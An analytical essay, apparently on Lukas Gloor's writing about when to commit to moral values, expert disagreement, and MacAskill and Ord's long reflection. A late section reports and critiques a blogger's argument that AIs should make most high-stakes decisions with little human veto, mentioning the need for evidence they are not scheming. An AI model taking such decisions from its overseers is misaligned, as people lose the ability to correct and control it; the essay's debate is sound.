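Gloor ends his ninth post with what he calls a subjective list of reasons for keeping values open and for committing early. Some people put off forming convictions because every option feels a bit arbitrary and they fear reasoning in the wrong way. Gloor calls this a bad reason if they haven't considered that the feeling may never go away without practice. They never take the steps that could lead to a conviction, so they conclude that they must be far from ready. He also thinks it is a mistake to distrust one's own intuitions merely because other people's differ, or to wait for moral realism out of an unexamined belief that nothing matters without it.

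A person has good reason to wait before settling her values if she has tried to form an opinion and still doesn't know what to think, or if she suspects that her whole picture of the moral options is incomplete or confused and that more science and philosophy would change it.

One bad reason for committing early is the belief that an anti-realist can't be wrong about her values. Another is the belief that a rational agent must have a precise utility function, which makes under-defined values seem unacceptable. Gloor approves of committing early when someone can't help being convinced and understands the alternatives well. He suggests that she check her understanding with the ideological Turing test, in which she tries to state an opposing view so well that its supporters would take her for one of them. He also accepts early commitment from someone whose views feel too important to risk and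 who doubts that she could protect them from unwanted drift during reflection.

The ideological Turing test is demanding, but it only measures how well she understands views that people already hold, and Dai worries about arguments that nobody has thought of yet. The fear of drift is harder to accept as a good reason, because anyone who cares enough about a view could appeal to it, however badly they arrived at that view, including Gloor's 14-year-old convert to Ayn Rand. That fear is only convincing when combined with the requirement to understand the alternatives.

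### The wager on a single mountain

Uncertainty about metaethics might seem to favor waiting. If there is one correct morality, a person who commits early could miss it, and if there isn't, she seems to lose little by keeping an open mind. Gloor examines this wager for naturalist realism, the kind of realism that predicts convergence. He discusses the wager on non-naturalist realism separately and thinks it works only for someone who has already made following irreducibly normative facts her life goal.

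Gloor explains the naturalist wager by returning to his foggy mountain landscape, this time with a walker who wants to do good. If fog covers nearly everything, she should keep looking whatever she believes about metaethics. The wager works for her if the fog seems to have lifted and she sees several mountains, none of which attracts her more than the others. Picking one then feels arbitrary, and she loses nothing by looking further, since the mountains might turn out to be foothills of a single peak.

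Suppose someone has already committed to putting the relief of suffering first because that seems to her the best account of what doing good means. To become fully open-minded again, she would have to give up that commitment. Gloor argues that if she has understood the moral options correctly, this loss would be just as bad as missing the true morality. Whether naturalist realism is true depends on whether other careful thinkers would settle on the same account. Her own reasons for caring are the same either way, so she has no special reason to act as though realism were true. The less likely she thinks realism is, the less reason she has to reopen the question.

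This argument is persuasive about the stakes but may overstate what she could lose by reconsidering. If her conviction can survive open-minded reflection, she will return to it and lose only time. She loses the conviction only if reflection changes her mind, and then it matters whether it did so for good reasons or because of something like the order in which she met the arguments. The argument therefore relies on Gloor's view that reflection can move a person from one defensible position to another for no good reason. He also grants that some uncertainty always remains, so even someone with settled values has some reason to keep reflecting.

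### Why favor one of several defensible views?

A critic might ask why the settled walker still cares which mountain is hers once she has noticed the others. Gloor imagines a dialogue in which the critic objects that arbitrariness has no place in morality. He replies with his comparison to athletic fitness. When people who long to be fit learn that there is more than one way to be fit, some will find that they want to run marathons and others won't mind which sport they train for, and neither group is making a mistake.

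Gloor thinks that moral motivation can work the same way. Suppose someone reads Singer's argument about saving a drowning child and comes to believe that spending money on fighting poverty is better than buying a luxury watch. She cares because of the people she could help, not because she expected every careful thinker to agree with her. If she then forms a view on population ethics, learning that careful thinkers won't all agree about it need not weaken her view. If moral realism were true, their disagreement would be a sign that she had made a mistake, and it would trouble her. Gloor says that when people see the options clearly, they find that they either have a strong opinion or don't. He told Dai that forming a conviction can feel more like "a discovery about who we are" than a careful choice.

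The comparison explains how someone can be committed to a view she knows others may reasonably reject, but it is less useful for deciding when to commit. A runner who settled on the marathon at fourteen without trying a sprint may have chosen badly by her own standards.

### Does expert disagreement call for less confidence?

In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments*, Davis illustrates how weak philosophical evidence can be with Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which tested five views in population ethics against twelve cases. Every view had counterintuitive implications in at least one case, and people can reasonably disagree about which implications are worth accepting. Davis finds it hard to believe that anyone could be 90% sure of a view on such evidence. He also imagines a dispute over ten theories of the origin of life. He thinks even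 a biologist in the field should give a favorite theory a probability not much above 0.2, though many would claim 0.75 or higher.

Gloor called anti-realism "obviously true" in the comments, and Davis pointed out that most English-speaking philosophers lean toward realism. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 62% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism, as Carini reports in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*. Some of that majority may hold only the minimalist realism that Gloor accepts. But he conceded that philosophers would still disagree if the surveys used his definition.

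He replied that he had only meant he had no doubts himself. Experts on both sides are often confident too, so anyone who thinks such confidence is imprudent has to explain why those experts still count as experts. He also noted that about 70% of philosophers of religion are theists, which he thinks should make people less willing to defer to a profession. He would rather listen to effective altruists, because they organize their lives around the answers.

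This reply weakens the case for deferring to experts, but it doesn't show that Gloor's own confidence is reliable. If confident experts hold incompatible views, many of them must be wrong, so feeling certain is weak evidence of being right. Effective altruists may also share blind spots. When Gloor told Dai that few people had challenged his central arguments, another commenter warned that the community's early members had shaped what it questions. Gloor then revised his claim to say that the lack of objections meant the burden of proof was no longer on him. Dai explained the silence differently, saying he didn't think it was worth his time to argue against individual positions when few people held them and he was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

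Dai makes his general case for doubt in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). As an intern at a software company, he had to test a random number generator that a colleague had invented for use in security. He had no experience with this kind of code-breaking, yet quickly found a way to predict the generator's output. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to trust their own untested designs. Philosophers rarely get this lesson, because hardly anyone can refute a philosophical position so cleanly, and a determined defender can accept any strange implication. One commenter noted that the comparison is imperfect, because metaethics has no theory as thoroughly tested as the algorithms programmers can fall back on.

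Disagreement has different implications for metaethics and for values. Whether moral realism is true presumably has one answer, so Gloor needs to explain why so many philosophers get it wrong. If anti-realism is true, we should expect disagreement over population ethics, and it needn't count against anyone's view. But Gloor's reason for discounting disagreement about values is only as strong as his case for anti-realism, and someone who is 70% sure of anti-realism should still give other people's moral views some weight as evidence.

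How much a person should doubt her views also depends on what she plans to do with them. Dai says in a footnote that he has no objection to people developing new metaethical ideas, but is warning them against relying on such ideas in highly consequential ways. A donor who is convinced that reducing suffering comes first can give accordingly and redirect her donations if she changes her mind. She would need much stronger grounds for an irreversible decision.

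## What Gloor's view means for a long reflection

Some decisions bind everyone who comes later. If humanity settled other galaxies according to one vision of a good society, people who later found the vision mistaken might be unable to undo the results. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord therefore propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible.

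### The case for a long delay

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects much of what the two philosophers have said about the idea. In interviews from 2018, MacAskill says that humanity would first have to reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then build a society that keeps as many options open as possible. He pictures perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far better technology and knowledge than ours, and elsewhere suggests a million years. Ord guesses in *The Precipice* (2020) that reflecting for centuries or more would be worthwhile, and for longer still before settling other galaxies. He says life and most kinds of progress would continue in the meantime, and compares the period to the Renaissance.

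MacAskill bases his argument on past moral errors. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so we are probably making equally serious mistakes. We would lose little by waiting, compared with making one of them permanent. Earth may stay habitable for up to a billion years, and a 10,000-year wait would be a thousandth of one percent of that.

This case requires only that some futures be much worse than others and that people could get better at telling which, even if they don't all converge on the same values. Gloor can accept both, since he thinks that many moral views are mistaken and expects further moral insights. MacAskill hopes for a goal that many value systems can share, but he also allows for a compromise in which part of civilization pursues art and flourishing while another part pursues pure bliss. If well-informed people still disagreed after a long reflection,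 he would be more doubtful that there was a fact to find.

Ord aims higher, wanting the reflection to reach a final answer about the best kind of future and a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later. Humanity could act before it had the full answer, as long as it was confident enough in the broad shape of its goal before each irreversible step. If Gloor is right, humanity may not reach even that much confidence on population ethics, which bears directly on what to do with other galaxies. People who waited for a consensus on whether to fill them with happy beings might wait forever. Ord suggests that choices which close off many others, such as deliberate extinction, could require a large supermajority. If the same rule covered settling space, a minority opposed to it could get its way by prolonging the delay indefinitely.

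### Reflecting without urgent causes

The forum author Larks (2022) criticized the proposal in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. Gloor explained in the comments that he had written about a more general class of reflection procedures, in which an individual or a whole society pauses to think about values for a long time. The long reflection belongs to this class, so its designers would face the same kinds of choices as a visitor to the lakeside mansion, such as how people should learn about the arguments and whether they should alter their minds.

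Unlike the lone visitor, a society could compare different cultures to learn how local conditions shape people's values. In passages that Larks quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes keeping many cultures going and letting people migrate fairly freely between them. But all of these cultures would have the same safety and the same ban on spreading to other stars, so comparing them couldn't show how those conditions affect everyone's values.

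Gloor thinks one such effect, the "lack of morally urgent causes", is especially underappreciated. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he discusses an essay in which Nate Soares describes the desperation of someone who would gladly devote her life to the world's hundredth biggest problem but can't, because 99 bigger ones come first. Gloor believes this feeling leads many people to build their identity around altruism. Inside the mansion, there are no poor people to help and no factory farms to close, so working out one's values might feel more like finally writing a novel than like a mission.

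Gloor expects this to change which causes people adopt. They would be more likely to see themselves as protecting plans for a future utopia than as fighting present injustice. He says the effect is neither good nor bad in itself, and it is hard to say which situation distorts people's judgment more. A nurse in a famine may understand something about hunger that a comfortable philosopher misses, but her desperation could also make it hard for her to weigh other goods fairly.

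The effect matters particularly for the dispute over whether preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. After centuries of safety, the people debating this might never have met anyone in severe pain. They could study history or enter simulations of hardship, but someone would have to decide how much hardship to include and how vivid to make it. Gloor offers no experiment showing how large the effect would be. His reasoning is plausible, though, and MacAskill's plan would deliberately create the conditions for the effect, since MacAskill wants humanity to remove the threat of extinction first and perhaps end poverty along the way.

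### Reflecting without competition

Gloor adopts Wei Dai's related observation that human debate is closely tied to competition for resources and status. People argue partly to show that they are intelligent, loyal or wealthy. If a reflection procedure removed this incentive, people might think more carefully and reach what Gloor calls "purer" conclusions.

But competition may also keep people from adopting values they couldn't live by. Suppose a woman concludes in the mansion that her own children deserve no more of her concern than a stranger's. In ordinary life she would soon find out whether she could act on this, but in the mansion she may write it into the document that defines her idealized values without ever testing it. Gloor worries that values formed this way could become disconnected from what normally motivates people, and perhaps more extreme.

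Her inability to live by the principle wouldn't show that the principle was wrong, because people often fail to do what they rightly believe they should. The failure would matter more to an anti-realist who thinks her values depend on what she can wholeheartedly make her own than to a realist, who could regard it as simple weakness.

A long reflection also probably wouldn't remove competition. One person in a mansion has nobody to impress, but ten billion people debating the purpose of civilization would have plenty of status to compete for. They might stop competing in ways that reward being right about the world and keep competing in ways that reward being popular.

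### Would a pause make people worse at thinking?

Larks fears something close to this. In the past, a tribe with badly mistaken beliefs could no longer hunt well, an army that misunderstood the world lost wars, and a firm that misjudged its customers lost money. A long reflection would weaken these checks, but ideas would still spread for bad reasons, for example because they are fun to believe or because believers shun anyone who doubts them. Larks thinks ideas that have little to do with truth have taken hold more firmly in universities, where advancement depends on the opinion of one's peers, than in businesses, where investors care more about results.

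Larks adds that without economic growth, one person can gain only at another's expense. People would then put their effort into politics and use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Such arguments are propaganda, because the people making them chose the conclusion in advance.

Migration might provide a check, since people reveal something about a society by moving to it. Larks replies that a society could look attractive because it lives off other societies. If one country raises many children and a slightly happier one raises none, migration would favor the second, which couldn't exist without the first. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might have to limit how populous any single country becomes. A country at its limit would have to turn people away, and nobody could then tell how many wanted to come.

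Gloor called the essay a "great post" and singled out the part on truth-seeking, which covers everything above except migration. He had wanted to make some of the same points but lacked good examples. In his comment, he didn't address Larks's conclusion that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and the settlement of space rather than before them.

Defenders can answer that Larks is attacking a stricter pause than Ord proposes. Ord would delay only major irreversible steps, so firms could still fail and engineers could still learn that a bridge design doesn't work. Larks concedes that the proposal may not prohibit growth, though a ban on leaving the solar system would eventually limit resources. Defenders can also question how well competition tracks moral truth, since Aristotle lived amid constant war and busy trade and still didn't conclude that slavery was wrong.

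Larks anticipates this second reply and argues that practical work trains habits, such as following a chain of logic, that people can then apply to ethics. That is a reason to keep science and industry going during a long reflection, but a much weaker reason to settle other galaxies before finishing it, since a civilization confined to one solar system would still have plenty of practical problems to solve.

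### A personal AI adviser for everyone

People could each reflect on their own and then bargain, instead of reflecting together. MacAskill mentions dividing the universe equally among the ten billion people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He thinks the result would be pretty good but possibly not the best, because many people might fail to find the correct morality, if there is one.

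Gloor is pessimistic about leaving reflection to individuals, even with AI to help them. In the comments on *Reminder* in 2025, he wrote that giving people their own "aligned" AIs (ones that reliably serve their users) for personal reflection "will likely go poorly". He expects the pitfalls he had already listed, such as addiction and unfairly persuasive arguments, to lead to outcomes that nobody would want for those people or for humanity as a whole. An AI that does whatever its user asks could lead her into these pitfalls.

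He also sees a political difficulty in deciding how to distribute influence over the future and how people will reflect and vote. Even if AI researchers proposed the right method, they would have to convince others that they were at least trying to be fair and had done a good job given the trade-offs. Otherwise critics could accuse them of serving themselves or some hateful ideology.

Dai worries about the people doing the reflecting. He thinks AI researchers tend to imagine helping someone like themselves, who knows that her values are uncertain and wants to examine them. An AI could keep such a person safe and gather resources for her while she works out her values. But many people have no interest in careful philosophy, and ordinary conversations can change their values in arbitrary and even extreme ways. Dai argues that giving these people "god-like powers" over the universe and themselves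 could be as catastrophic as a takeover by hostile AI, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the universe.

Gloor and Dai fear similar outcomes but disagree about the remedy. Dai thinks we may need to understand what values are, or how to do philosophy well, before we can say what it means to help an unreflective person. He fears that people who rely on a mistaken metaethical theory will make matters worse. Gloor agrees that this criticism applies to anti-realists who assume that everyone has well-defined idealized values, with no backup plan in case someone doesn't.

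If Gloor were organizing moral reflection, he would study how people settle on goals in ways that they endorse on reflection and that others come to regard as wise. He would then try to create good conditions for doing so and guard against the known pitfalls. He would also look for fair ways to treat people whose reflection never gets started or keeps veering in strange directions. He believes this would leave people enough room to go their own way, but he would understand if moral realists, or people as uncertain as Dai, were unhappy with him in charge.

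Their unhappiness would be reasonable, because whoever decides that someone's reflection has veered off needs a standard for what counts as strange. Most people would agree that a man who has spent centuries in pleasure simulations has veered off, but they would disagree about a woman who emerges convinced that the universe should contain no life. The organizer's own moral views would influence whether she gets help or a vote.

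### Good waystations and near-best futures

MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, he uses "viatopia" for a state in which society is heading toward a "near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state. He compares the approach to educating a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. A society can likewise pursue things useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares it to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the outcomes open.

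If Gloor is right, deliberation would shape a society's values just as education shapes what a teenager comes to want. MacAskill wants debate to be structured so that better arguments win. The designers of that debate would need a way to tell better arguments from merely persuasive ones. In his list of pitfalls, Gloor imagines a story like Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* that would win over most people, and such a story could win a debate without being right.

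"Near-best" implies some standard for ranking futures, even though viatopia doesn't depend on universal agreement. A realist can take that standard to be the moral truth, while an anti-realist can take it to be her own idealized values or a compromise among many people's. Supporters with very different hopes could therefore work toward viatopia together and discover only later that they disagree about what should come after it.

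MacAskill no longer relies on moral agreement emerging by itself. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that even under reasonably good conditions, we shouldn't expect future decision-makers to both avoid all major moral mistakes and be motivated to promote whatever is good. They don't think present moral agreement or past moral progress is a strong reason for optimism. In their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they also ask how far groups with different moral views could get through compromise and trade.

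This prediction supports Gloor's anti-realism less than it may seem to. Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking what real societies will do, and people could fail to act on a moral truth because they don't care about it. The naturalist realism that Gloor rejects implies only that careful reasoners would agree under ideal conditions. Bargaining is useful on either view because the parties don't have to settle who is right.

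### Handing the question to AI

In 2018, MacAskill said that telling AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he had some sympathy for moral realism. He wanted AIs to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people made the judgments, or at least for AIs to take over decisions only gradually.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, provided they would change their priorities in response to good moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming and are good at philosophy, and should test them on less important decisions. An early handover, on this view, should be reversible.

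Bentham's Bulldog doubts that giving people good advice would be enough, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. They would probably also ignore an AI that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans veto the AIs' decisions to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

The chess comparison works because both players agree on what counts as winning. A superintelligent AI might be much better than we are at finding a moral truth, if there is one. If several views of population ethics are defensible, though, greater skill may not determine which one to pursue. An AI could still point out factual errors and inconsistencies, but someone would have to choose among the remaining views.

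Bentham's Bulldog plans for this possibility by proposing that the AIs follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise give each moral theory influence in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. In one example, half of humanity would want to maximize total welfare, 30% would hold a view centered on the people a choice affects, and 20% would count an extra life as good only above a certain level of welfare. The shares matter a great deal because the best world on the first view could be actively bad on the third.

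The first part of this plan assumes a privileged endpoint only if moral realism is true. The second part assumes there is a fact about where each person's reflection would end, though it doesn't require people to agree. Gloor's account puts that assumption in doubt. If a person could reach different views depending on whom she reflected with or what she read first, the 50% might become 35% under another equally reasonable set-up. The AIs could average over many set-ups, but they would have to decide which ones to include. The plan could still rule out futures that almost everyone would reject under any set-up, such as galaxies full of torture chambers.

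It would also be hard to check whether the AIs had reasoned well. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, and thinks it reasonably likely, but not guaranteed, that AIs can do good philosophy. People might also select against AIs whose moral conclusions seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre, a concern raised on a Forethought podcast about the subject.

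### Relying on a reflection that may never happen

All these plans concern futures in which someone gets to deliberate. In 2018, Gloor doubted that such a future was the most likely outcome. His post *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* is about moral views that in practice prioritize preventing bad outcomes, such as vast suffering. Upside-focused views instead prioritize achieving very good futures.

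Some effective altruists argued that preventing extinction should be a top priority even for someone who gives upside-focused views only a 1–20% probability. They reasoned that if humanity survives, our wiser descendants can work out which view is right, and if it is a downside-focused one, they can decide not to settle space or to do so very carefully.

Gloor replied that this plan protects downside-focused values where protection matters least. If careful, compassionate people control the future, they will already have averted most of the terrible outcomes. He expected most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control. For example, a donor who pays for asteroid defenses makes humanity more likely to survive, but does little to ensure that the survivors will reflect before they act.

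He gave the option-value argument some weight. Our descendants will know more than we do, and a discovery in a field such as infinite ethics could change how we think about these risks. He thought the value of keeping options open could become highly relevant for someone who gives upside-focused views a reasonably large probability. In the 2025 discussion of *Reminder*, he still complained that people make the argument "in a very misleading way".

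Gloor argues that we can't count on a long reflection to correct our neglect, so the possibility of one is a poor reason to postpone work on preventing the worst futures. His argument isn't an objection to holding a long reflection if humanity gets the chance.
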